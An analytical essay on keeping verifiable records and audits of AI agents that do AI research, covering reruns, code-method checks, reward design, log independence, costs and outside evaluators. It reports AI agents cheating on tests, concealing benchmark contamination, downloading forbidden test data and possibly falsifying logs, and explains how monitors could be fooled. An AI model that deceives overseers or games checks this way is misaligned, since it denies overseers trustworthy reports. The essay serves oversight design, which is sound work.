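| The same code and data with new seeds | The gain wasn't just luck | The 40 benchmark questions are still in the training text |
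| The new model on fresh questions | The model improved at the task | The agents' explanation of the improvement |

A company that wants to catch invented scores needs to repeat the run with its original seed, on hardware set up to do its sums in a fixed order. The rerun then repeats any luck the first run had, so luck can't explain a different score. A new seed is a poor test of honesty because the best of 400 runs will usually have had some luck. A disappointing result could mean that the agents made up the original score or that they reported it truthfully.

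The auditor should choose which runs to repeat only after the agents have handed over the record. Otherwise, the agents could take care with those runs and be careless with the rest. Even so, if the record lists 400 runs and the auditor repeats 20 at random, there is only a 5 percent chance of including one particular false entry. The auditor should also repeat the winning run, whether or not it is in the random sample.

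The first two kinds of rerun don't reveal errors in the code. Meiklejohn's program would have produced the same inflated score every time, because the faulty split was part of the code. Ding and colleagues found that this limitation matters in practice. Of the nine systems in their survey that ran the whole loop of experiments without people, seven relied only on mechanical reruns, one claimed validation without an outside check, and the only one with external validation was older than today's language models.

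Mathematical proofs are easier to verify than data mixtures. When an agent writes a proof in a formal language, a simple program can check each step, so nobody has to trust the agent's account of how it found the proof. For a data mixture, the closest substitute is a test the agents have never seen, and that test becomes less reliable each time they learn their results.

### Comparing the method with the code

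An auditor could have caught Meiklejohn's problems by checking whether the code did what the method required. Rasheed and colleagues want the links between claims and evidence to expose contradictions. The claim "We tested on unseen performances" would then link to the lines that split the data, and a reader could see that the code contradicts the claim.

Meiklejohn goes further and wants software to make the comparison during the work, because he argues that a natural-language instruction can describe a safeguard but cannot enforce it. The program should reject any split that puts one performance on both sides, keep the reserved recordings locked until someone releases them, and stop if the code departs from the method.

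*DiscoveryAgent* describes a system that downloaded forbidden test data during its protein project. The developers then blocked the relevant web addresses, isolated system files, and used an audit agent to confirm that the system didn't do so again. The rival system Kosmos also retrieved benchmark answers from the internet during its run, so the developers excluded it from that comparison.

If the code matches the stated method, the agents did what they said they would do, but the method itself may still be bad. The auditor also needs the code that actually ran. If the infrastructure stores a hash of that code with each score, nobody can later present a tidier version as the original. Some rules are also hard to turn into software. A program can check that no performance appears twice, but it can't easily check that the agents chose a fair benchmark.

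### Keeping records out of the reward

All these checks become harder if training teaches agents to produce records that look good. Suppose a company starts with equal numbers of two kinds of agent, and every piece of their work has some fault. Candid agents report the fault and get 60 percent of their work approved by reviewers, while smooth agents leave it out and get 90 percent approved. Each month, the company copies its agents in proportion to how much of their work was approved.

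The ratio of candid to smooth agents then shrinks by a third each month, because 0.6 ÷ 0.9 = 2/3. Candid agents make up 40 percent of the total after one month and about 12 percent after five. This happens even if no agent intends anything and no manager wants it.

Spot checks can reverse the trend if they are frequent enough. If reviewers catch and reject a share *p* of the smooth agents' otherwise successful work, the approval rate for that work falls to 0.9 × (1 − *p*). This rate drops below 0.6 only when *p* exceeds one third, so smooth agents keep gaining if reviewers catch less. Even if reviewers catch more, the company will favour whichever omissions its checks tend to miss.

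Luo and colleagues found a related bias in how two research systems, The AI Scientist v2 and Agent Laboratory, choose which projects to write up. Both used a scoring mechanism that had access to test results. The researchers gave it sets of five candidate projects and swapped the test scores so that the candidate with the worst training and validation results had the best test score. The AI Scientist v2 chose that candidate in 49 percent of 200 trials, but never when the test scores agreed with the other results. Agent Laboratory chose it 10 percent of the time, compared with 1 percent when the scores agreed. The mechanism favored projects with high test scores, and the finished paper would include only the chosen project.

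The obvious remedy is to avoid rewarding agents for how their records look. METR (2026) gave OpenAI credit for doing a version of this when it chose not to train GPT-5.6 Sol against its chain of thought. A model that loses reward whenever it writes that it is taking a shortcut may learn to keep taking the shortcut without mentioning it. METR thinks OpenAI's restraint reduced the pressure to conceal such behavior.

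Keeping records out of the reward removes one reason for agents to mislead, but a given record may still be false. An agent rewarded for the benchmark score still benefits if nobody finds out about the 40 questions. Researchers also put pressure on agents to write pleasing summaries when they keep using the ones whose summaries they enjoy. And if nothing rewards good summaries, agents may write bad ones. A company could compromise by rewarding summaries only for statements that software can check against captured records, such as the number of runs and the files used. It would have to exclude the agents' stated reasons and doubts, because rewarding those would mostly teach agents to write what reviewers like to hear.

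### Whether abler agents will defeat any record

Some people think that this effort will fail when it matters most, because a sufficiently capable agent could make every file consistent with a false story. The evidence above doesn't rule this out. None of the experiments tested auditors against a capable agent that was falsifying its own logs. The agents that hid mistakes at OpenAI wrote their intentions in notes that the company could read, which a more careful agent might not do.

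Better behaviour would also be hard to interpret. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, METR took some comfort from how obvious the model's misconduct was, but warned that far fewer visible problems in a later model could increase its concern. The later model might have learned to avoid detection. The percentages alone can't show whether the fall in concealment from 2.15 to 0.27 percent means that GPT-6 Astra has improved or that it conceals more skilfully.

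The usual reply is that a false account has to agree with many traces. To hide the 40 benchmark questions, an agent would have to make its account agree with the list of downloads, the record of files that the mixing script opened, the hash of the training text, and a replay that produces the same model from that text. If an agent had a 90 percent chance of altering any one trace unnoticed, it would have only about a 35 percent chance of altering ten separately guarded traces unnoticed (0.9 to the tenth power). A true account takes no extra work to keep consistent, because all the traces come from the same events.

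This reply is strong when the traces are independent. If one password opens all ten, the chance of faking them all goes back up to 90 percent. Many traces can make it hard to lie about what happened, but they do much less to expose a false reason. An agent might pick a data mixture because it resembles the benchmark, then give a more respectable reason. It has no traces to falsify, because it opened the files and ran the code it said it did. To detect the false reason, the company has to test the agent's behaviour or the finished model.

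How independent the traces are also depends on who builds the logging system. At a company like Anthropic, where Claude writes most of the merged code, agents may well write the software that logs their own work. If ten traces all pass through one agent-written program, they are closer to one independent trace than to ten. The company can keep at least some traces separate by having people write and review the code for them, and by leaving others, such as the electricity meter and the auditor's copy of the latest hash, under someone else's control.

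## What the records cost, and who pays

A company that builds independent logs and lets outsiders check them gets records that are harder to fake. Doing so creates five kinds of burden, and people outside the company bear some of it.

| Cost | What makes it grow | Who bears it |
|---|---|---|
| Capturing and storing records | The amount of data saved | The company's computing and engineering budget |
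| Checking them by machine | The number of actions agents take | Researchers or customers, who get fewer chips |
| Reading them | The number of changes people must understand | Staff and auditors |
| Delay | The time work waits for a reader | The company, and customers waiting for better models |
| Exposure | The number of people with access | The company, and anyone whose personal data is in the files |

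Storage and machine checks mostly take computing power. Reading takes skilled people, and a company can't add those as quickly as it adds chips.

### Storage and machine checks

Text is cheap to store. If each of the roughly 30,000 agents on Anthropic's main platform wrote 10 megabytes of text a day, or about 2.5 million word fragments, together they would produce 300 gigabytes a day and about 110 terabytes a year. At an assumed price of two cents per gigabyte per month, storing a full year's text would cost about $2,200 a month.

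The cost depends heavily on what the company saves. A word fragment takes about four bytes as text. In a model that computes 10,000 numbers in each of 100 layers, at two bytes per number, the activations for that fragment take two megabytes, or 500,000 times as much. Keeping a single day's activations for all the agents would cost $3 million a month. A rule to keep only the text, code, settings and model versions, rather than everything, would avoid this expense. If engineers later need the activations from one suspicious hour, they can recompute them by running the saved model on the saved text, apart from small rounding differences.

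These sums leave out the cost of the engineers who build the capture system and of any slowdown caused by writing to the log. A company can measure the slowdown on its own pipeline by running the same jobs with and without capture.

Agents spend some time waiting for machine checks. Anthropic's monitor usually clears an agent's action within seconds, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, and the company analysed more than a billion agent decisions in August 2026. Spread over 30,000 agents, that is about 1,100 decisions per agent per day. If each check took two seconds, an agent working around the clock would lose about 36 minutes a day, or 2.5 percent of its time.

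The checks also take computing power, but the figures quoted for this cover far more than record-keeping. According to some accounts of the September report, safety work took about 6 percent of the computing power that Anthropic used for AI research and development in the week of July 13 to 20. For research done by AI itself, the share was about 12 percent. Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) says that safety work includes alignment (making models behave as intended), interpretability and evaluations. Scripps News and Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, both write that 6 to 12 percent of Anthropic's computing resources go to "safety monitoring", depending on the kind of work, but these are shares of research computing, not of all the company's computing.

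The 12 percent figure doesn't measure the cost of keeping records or set an upper limit on the cost of monitoring. Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that Anthropic counted computing as capability work if it advanced safety and capability equally, and a system for logging experiments could easily fall into that group. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* adds that computing is an imperfect measure of safety investment because some safety research relies more on people.

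Whatever the true share, the computing has to be taken from some other use. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a company that divides its computing among capability research, safety research and customers. If extra safety computing comes from customers, new capabilities arrive on the same dates as before. If it comes from capability research, both the capabilities and the better services they would bring customers arrive later. Which source is better for customers depends on how much they gain when the period of rapid development ends. In the baseline case, an early shift of computing from customers to safety lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent. These numbers depend on what the model assumes about how well safety research works, so they are illustrations rather than forecasts. The model also covers only computing, not the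 time people spend reading records, which a company can't take from its customers.

### What an audit costs in hours

Bodkin and colleagues give a rare estimate of the time people would spend on a proposed pilot of comprehension audits, in which staff explain their work to outside examiners. The 22 audits would take about three months, with the hours estimated as follows:

| Work | Calculation | Hours |
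|---|---|---|
| Two auditors, full time | About three months | About 1,000 |
| Staff in audit meetings | 22 meetings × 4 people × 1.5 hours | 132 |
| Staff reviewing reports and findings | The remainder of the staff estimate | About 18 |
| Total | | About 1,150 |

That is about 52 hours per audit, including 45 hours of the auditors' time. Two weeks of onboarding for both auditors would add about 160 hours in total and raise the average to nearly 60 hours per audit, and the company would also have to set up their access. At an assumed $200 an hour, one audit would cost about $10,500 before onboarding. By comparison, Anthropic's agents used roughly $18,000 of computing on their whole project on weak models supervising strong ones.

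The staff estimate covers the examination but not the time teams would need to study their agents' work. If each of the 22 teams had to spend 16 more hours on this, that would add 352 hours, more than twice the 150 in the estimate. It is debatable whether these hours should count toward the audit, since the teams were supposed to understand the work anyway, but they would otherwise spend the time on something else.

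A company that wanted 1,000 audits a year would need about 52,000 hours of work, or 26 full-time people. Most would be auditors with the same expertise as the company's own researchers, and Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that such people are scarce. Sampling and screening out low-risk work limit the time needed.

Other kinds of reading also take a lot of time. Anthropic's monitor blocks one decision in 47,000, or about 21,000 a month. Spending five minutes on each would take nearly 1,800 hours a month, more than the entire pilot took.

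### Why review limits the pace

When one part of a process gets faster, the parts that don't speed up take a growing share of the time. In computing, this is known as Amdahl's law. If a share *p* of the work becomes *s* times as fast, the speedup of the whole process is

1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p* ÷ *s*).

Suppose a change to a training recipe used to take nine days of coding and experiments, and one day for someone to read and understand the result.

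| Situation | Coding and experiments | Reading | Total | Overall speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before agents | 9 days | 1 day | 10 days | None |
| Agents work 10 times as fast | 0.9 days | 1 day | 1.9 days | 5.3-fold |
| Agents work 100 times as fast | 0.09 days | 1 day | 1.09 days | 9.2-fold |
| Agents work 10 times as fast, and reading takes twice as long | 0.9 days | 2 days | 2.9 days | 3.4-fold |

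While reading takes a day, faster agents can't make the whole process more than ten times as fast. A second day of reading would have lengthened the old project by 10 percent, but it lengthens the new one by more than 50 percent. As agents improve, managers will therefore feel more pressure to cut the reading, even if it is as useful as before.

Reviewers also have more to read. The typical Anthropic engineer merges eight times as much code as in 2024, so a colleague who spent an hour a day reading an engineer's changes then would now need eight hours at the same speed. Anthropic says human code review has already become a bottleneck inside the company.

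Agents can keep working while people read, so the total delay can be less than the total reading time. But if agents finish five changes a week and the only qualified reader gets through three, after ten weeks 20 changes will be waiting, which is nearly seven weeks of reading. By then, the agents will have built on many of these changes, so rejecting one could mean throwing away several more.

METR estimates that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed, and its best guess, according to Globaia, was that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the speedup. Code rose eightfold, far more than the speed of progress, which is consistent with some bottleneck. However, the amount of code and the speed of progress are different measures, and a shortage of computing power or good ideas could hold back progress as much as a shortage of readers.

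### Recording any design or allowing only those people can follow

Letting agents adopt whatever works, as long as they record how they found it, takes storage and time. The stricter rule considered earlier, which allows only designs that people can follow, may also reduce performance.

The loss might be modest. Suppose people could follow only 100 of the weekend's 400 recipes, and that whether they could follow a recipe was unrelated to its quality. Under the same assumptions as for the random mixtures (a standard deviation of 0.3 points for true quality and 0.7 for luck), choosing from only those 100 would reduce the best-scoring recipe's expected real improvement by about 15 percent, from about 0.35 points to 0.30. The loss would be much larger if the strongest recipes were mostly ones people couldn't follow.

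In 2024, OpenAI researchers found a cost of this kind in a small setting, grade-school mathematics. When they trained a model only to get the right answers, its written solutions became harder for people to check. They then tried a prover-verifier game, in which a small model, the verifier, learned to judge whether solutions were correct. A larger model, the prover, learned to write correct solutions that the verifier would accept when given a "helpful" role, and wrong ones that would fool it when given a "sneaky" role. People with limited time could check the helpful prover's solutions more accurately. But the prover solved fewer problems than a model trained for correctness alone, a loss the researchers called a legibility tax.

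That experiment is weak evidence about how large the tax would be for a reward model or a data mixture, because it used models much weaker than today's and school mathematics problems, whose answers software can mark. The method also rewards a model for what its checker accepts, which could encourage the smooth but misleading accounts discussed earlier. The sneaky prover was meant to make the verifier harder to fool, but a company using the method for research records would still have to test whether the verifier was good enough.

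Ordinary code may be easier to keep readable. Anthropic counts code as good only if it works and another engineer can understand and build on it. Many of its staff thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and roughly as good by May 2026, though not everyone agreed. If agents can write clear code without making it slower, a rule requiring readable code has little downside. A rule requiring the idea behind the code to be explainable is riskier, because a clearly written program can still run a search whose winning result nobody can explain.

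For software that monitors agents, a slightly less accurate version that engineers can repair may be better than one that scores higher but fails for reasons they can't find.

### The company that waits

The main competitive objection is that a company waiting for readers will lose to one that doesn't. In the example above, each change takes 1.9 days with reading and 0.9 days without. Over 100 working days, the careful company makes about 52 changes and its rival about 111. If those changes are equally good, the rival will soon have the better model, and the careful company's standards will apply to a product that fewer people use.

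Similarly, Anthropic thinks more time would probably be good, but that a general slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it simply let the least cautious developers catch up. Bodkin and colleagues expect competition to pressure companies to gradually weaken their audits.

Lighter duties for low-stakes changes would remove most of the disadvantage. Suppose only one change in ten affects a reward model, the monitoring of agents or a safety test, and people read only those. The average change then takes one day, so the careful company makes 100 changes in the same period instead of 52 and is only 10 percent behind. But somebody has to decide which changes are low-stakes, and everyone involved would prefer to count most of them as such. The company could have auditors check a random sample of the changes that nobody read.

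Faster debugging can offset some of the time spent keeping and reading records, though probably not all of it. Suppose a team makes 200 changes a year and keeping good records takes 15 minutes of staff time per change, or 50 hours a year. If the records cut the search for a fault's cause from 24 hours to 4, three such faults a year are enough for them to save more time than they take. A full day of reading per change would take 1,600 hours, and the team would need 80 such faults to break even, so reading has to be justified mainly by the harm it prevents.

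Agents may also reduce these savings by getting better at debugging. When a routine upgrade at Anthropic began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave the problem to Claude with little explanation. Claude tested one setting at a time and found in about two hours that a debugging option was responsible. The work would normally take two or three days. A list of exactly what the upgrade had changed might have shortened the search further, but by about two hours at most. Preventing faults may be worth more than finding them faster. Anthropic estimates that an automated review of every code change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai website.

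The most complete answer to the objection is for everyone to follow the same rules. Bodkin and colleagues consider outside mandates the strongest protection against companies weakening their audits. One criterion in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, is that a policy should not systematically disadvantage more cautious companies and countries. A national law can bind domestic rivals but not foreign ones, and each company also needs a way to know that the others are complying.

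Anthropic considers computing power one of the most verifiable inputs to AI research (Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that each company log all its computing work in a database, with sample entries that include the user, type of chip, hours used, model and data. A good provenance record would already contain most of this information, so a company could use one system to track both provenance and computing. Dean and Larsen don't think the basic version would withstand determined cheating, but they argue that extra measures could limit the error to about 6 percent. Even an exact log of chip use wouldn't show whether the company's staff had understood the work.

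### Trade secrets and personal data

The more useful an experiment history is to an investigator, the more it is worth stealing. A rival with only the weekend's winning recipe would know one thing that works, but a rival with all 400 results and the reasons for each choice would also know what not to try, and could start from there.

The files can also contain personal data, such as the name of the researcher who approved each change, private messages in transcripts, and strangers' details in training text. European data protection law bars companies from keeping personal data for longer than they need it, which is hard to reconcile with keeping documentation for ten years. A company can reduce the problem by replacing names with codes and storing the key separately. It can also delete a text but keep its hash and source in the lineage, although it then can't repeat the training run exactly.

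It is harder to decide what outsiders should see. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues for publishing as much of the evidence about risk as possible. She doubts that outside evaluators can do much verifying yet, because companies' safety claims are too vague to confirm or refute. What they need to produce is concrete evidence, and she gives three reasons for making it public:

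- Companies could copy one another's safety methods and test them on their own systems. Competitors find it legally and socially difficult to share such details in private, and attempts to do so have gone badly.
- Scientists outside the companies could take part in setting standards. They would suffer from a catastrophe like everyone else, but have much less to gain from speed than the companies' employees do.
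- Readers could judge the evaluators. If a report gives only a verdict, nobody can tell a rigorous investigation from a friendly one.

Cotra accepts that companies will need to withhold some intellectual property. METR, where she works, did not publish its prompts or code when it investigated the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

A strong argument for confidential access is that it lets evaluators see much more. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their most capable internal models and read the models' raw chains of thought. It is hard to imagine all four publishing those. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies then decided which non-public evidence METR could disclose, but they had no editorial control over the public report. METR also stated that the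 redactions hid nothing important to its conclusions, except where it noted otherwise in the report.

That statement gives readers much of what they need without showing rivals how to copy the work. It is useful only if the evaluator can make it honestly, and Anthropic redacted too much of METR's later assessment of Anthropic's research speed for METR to do so.

For the weekend run, the company could sensibly publish what the change did and how well people had checked it, including the number of experiments, the skipped steps in the new model's answers, the results of tests for unwanted traits, and the fact that an agent had proposed the mixture. It could share the proportions, prompts and code only with confidential evaluators. Publishing the record's hash at the same time would let a court or regulator detect later changes without revealing the contents.

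### Who pays the outside readers

The more the evidence stays confidential, the more the public has to rely on the evaluators, so it matters who pays them. Anthropic has named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with access comparable to an employee's. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic will pay Accenture directly. Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group, and a group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

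Anthropic is also discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money. METR evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 under an unpaid agreement, although Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text. Working unpaid removes one conflict of interest, but it limits how much an evaluator can do. METR proposes investigating incidents by reading transcripts, interviewing employees and studying the training conditions that might have encouraged the behaviour. Each of these takes up scarce experts' time, which is expensive for a nonprofit paying its own way.

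Even an unpaid evaluator depends on the company, because it needs permission to come back and may hesitate to publish something that would end the arrangement. Bodkin and colleagues therefore favour mandatory audits in which the company can't choose its auditor. Companies could still pay for these audits, for example through a fee to a regulator that assigns the auditors, so that auditors wouldn't lose their next job for writing a harsh report.
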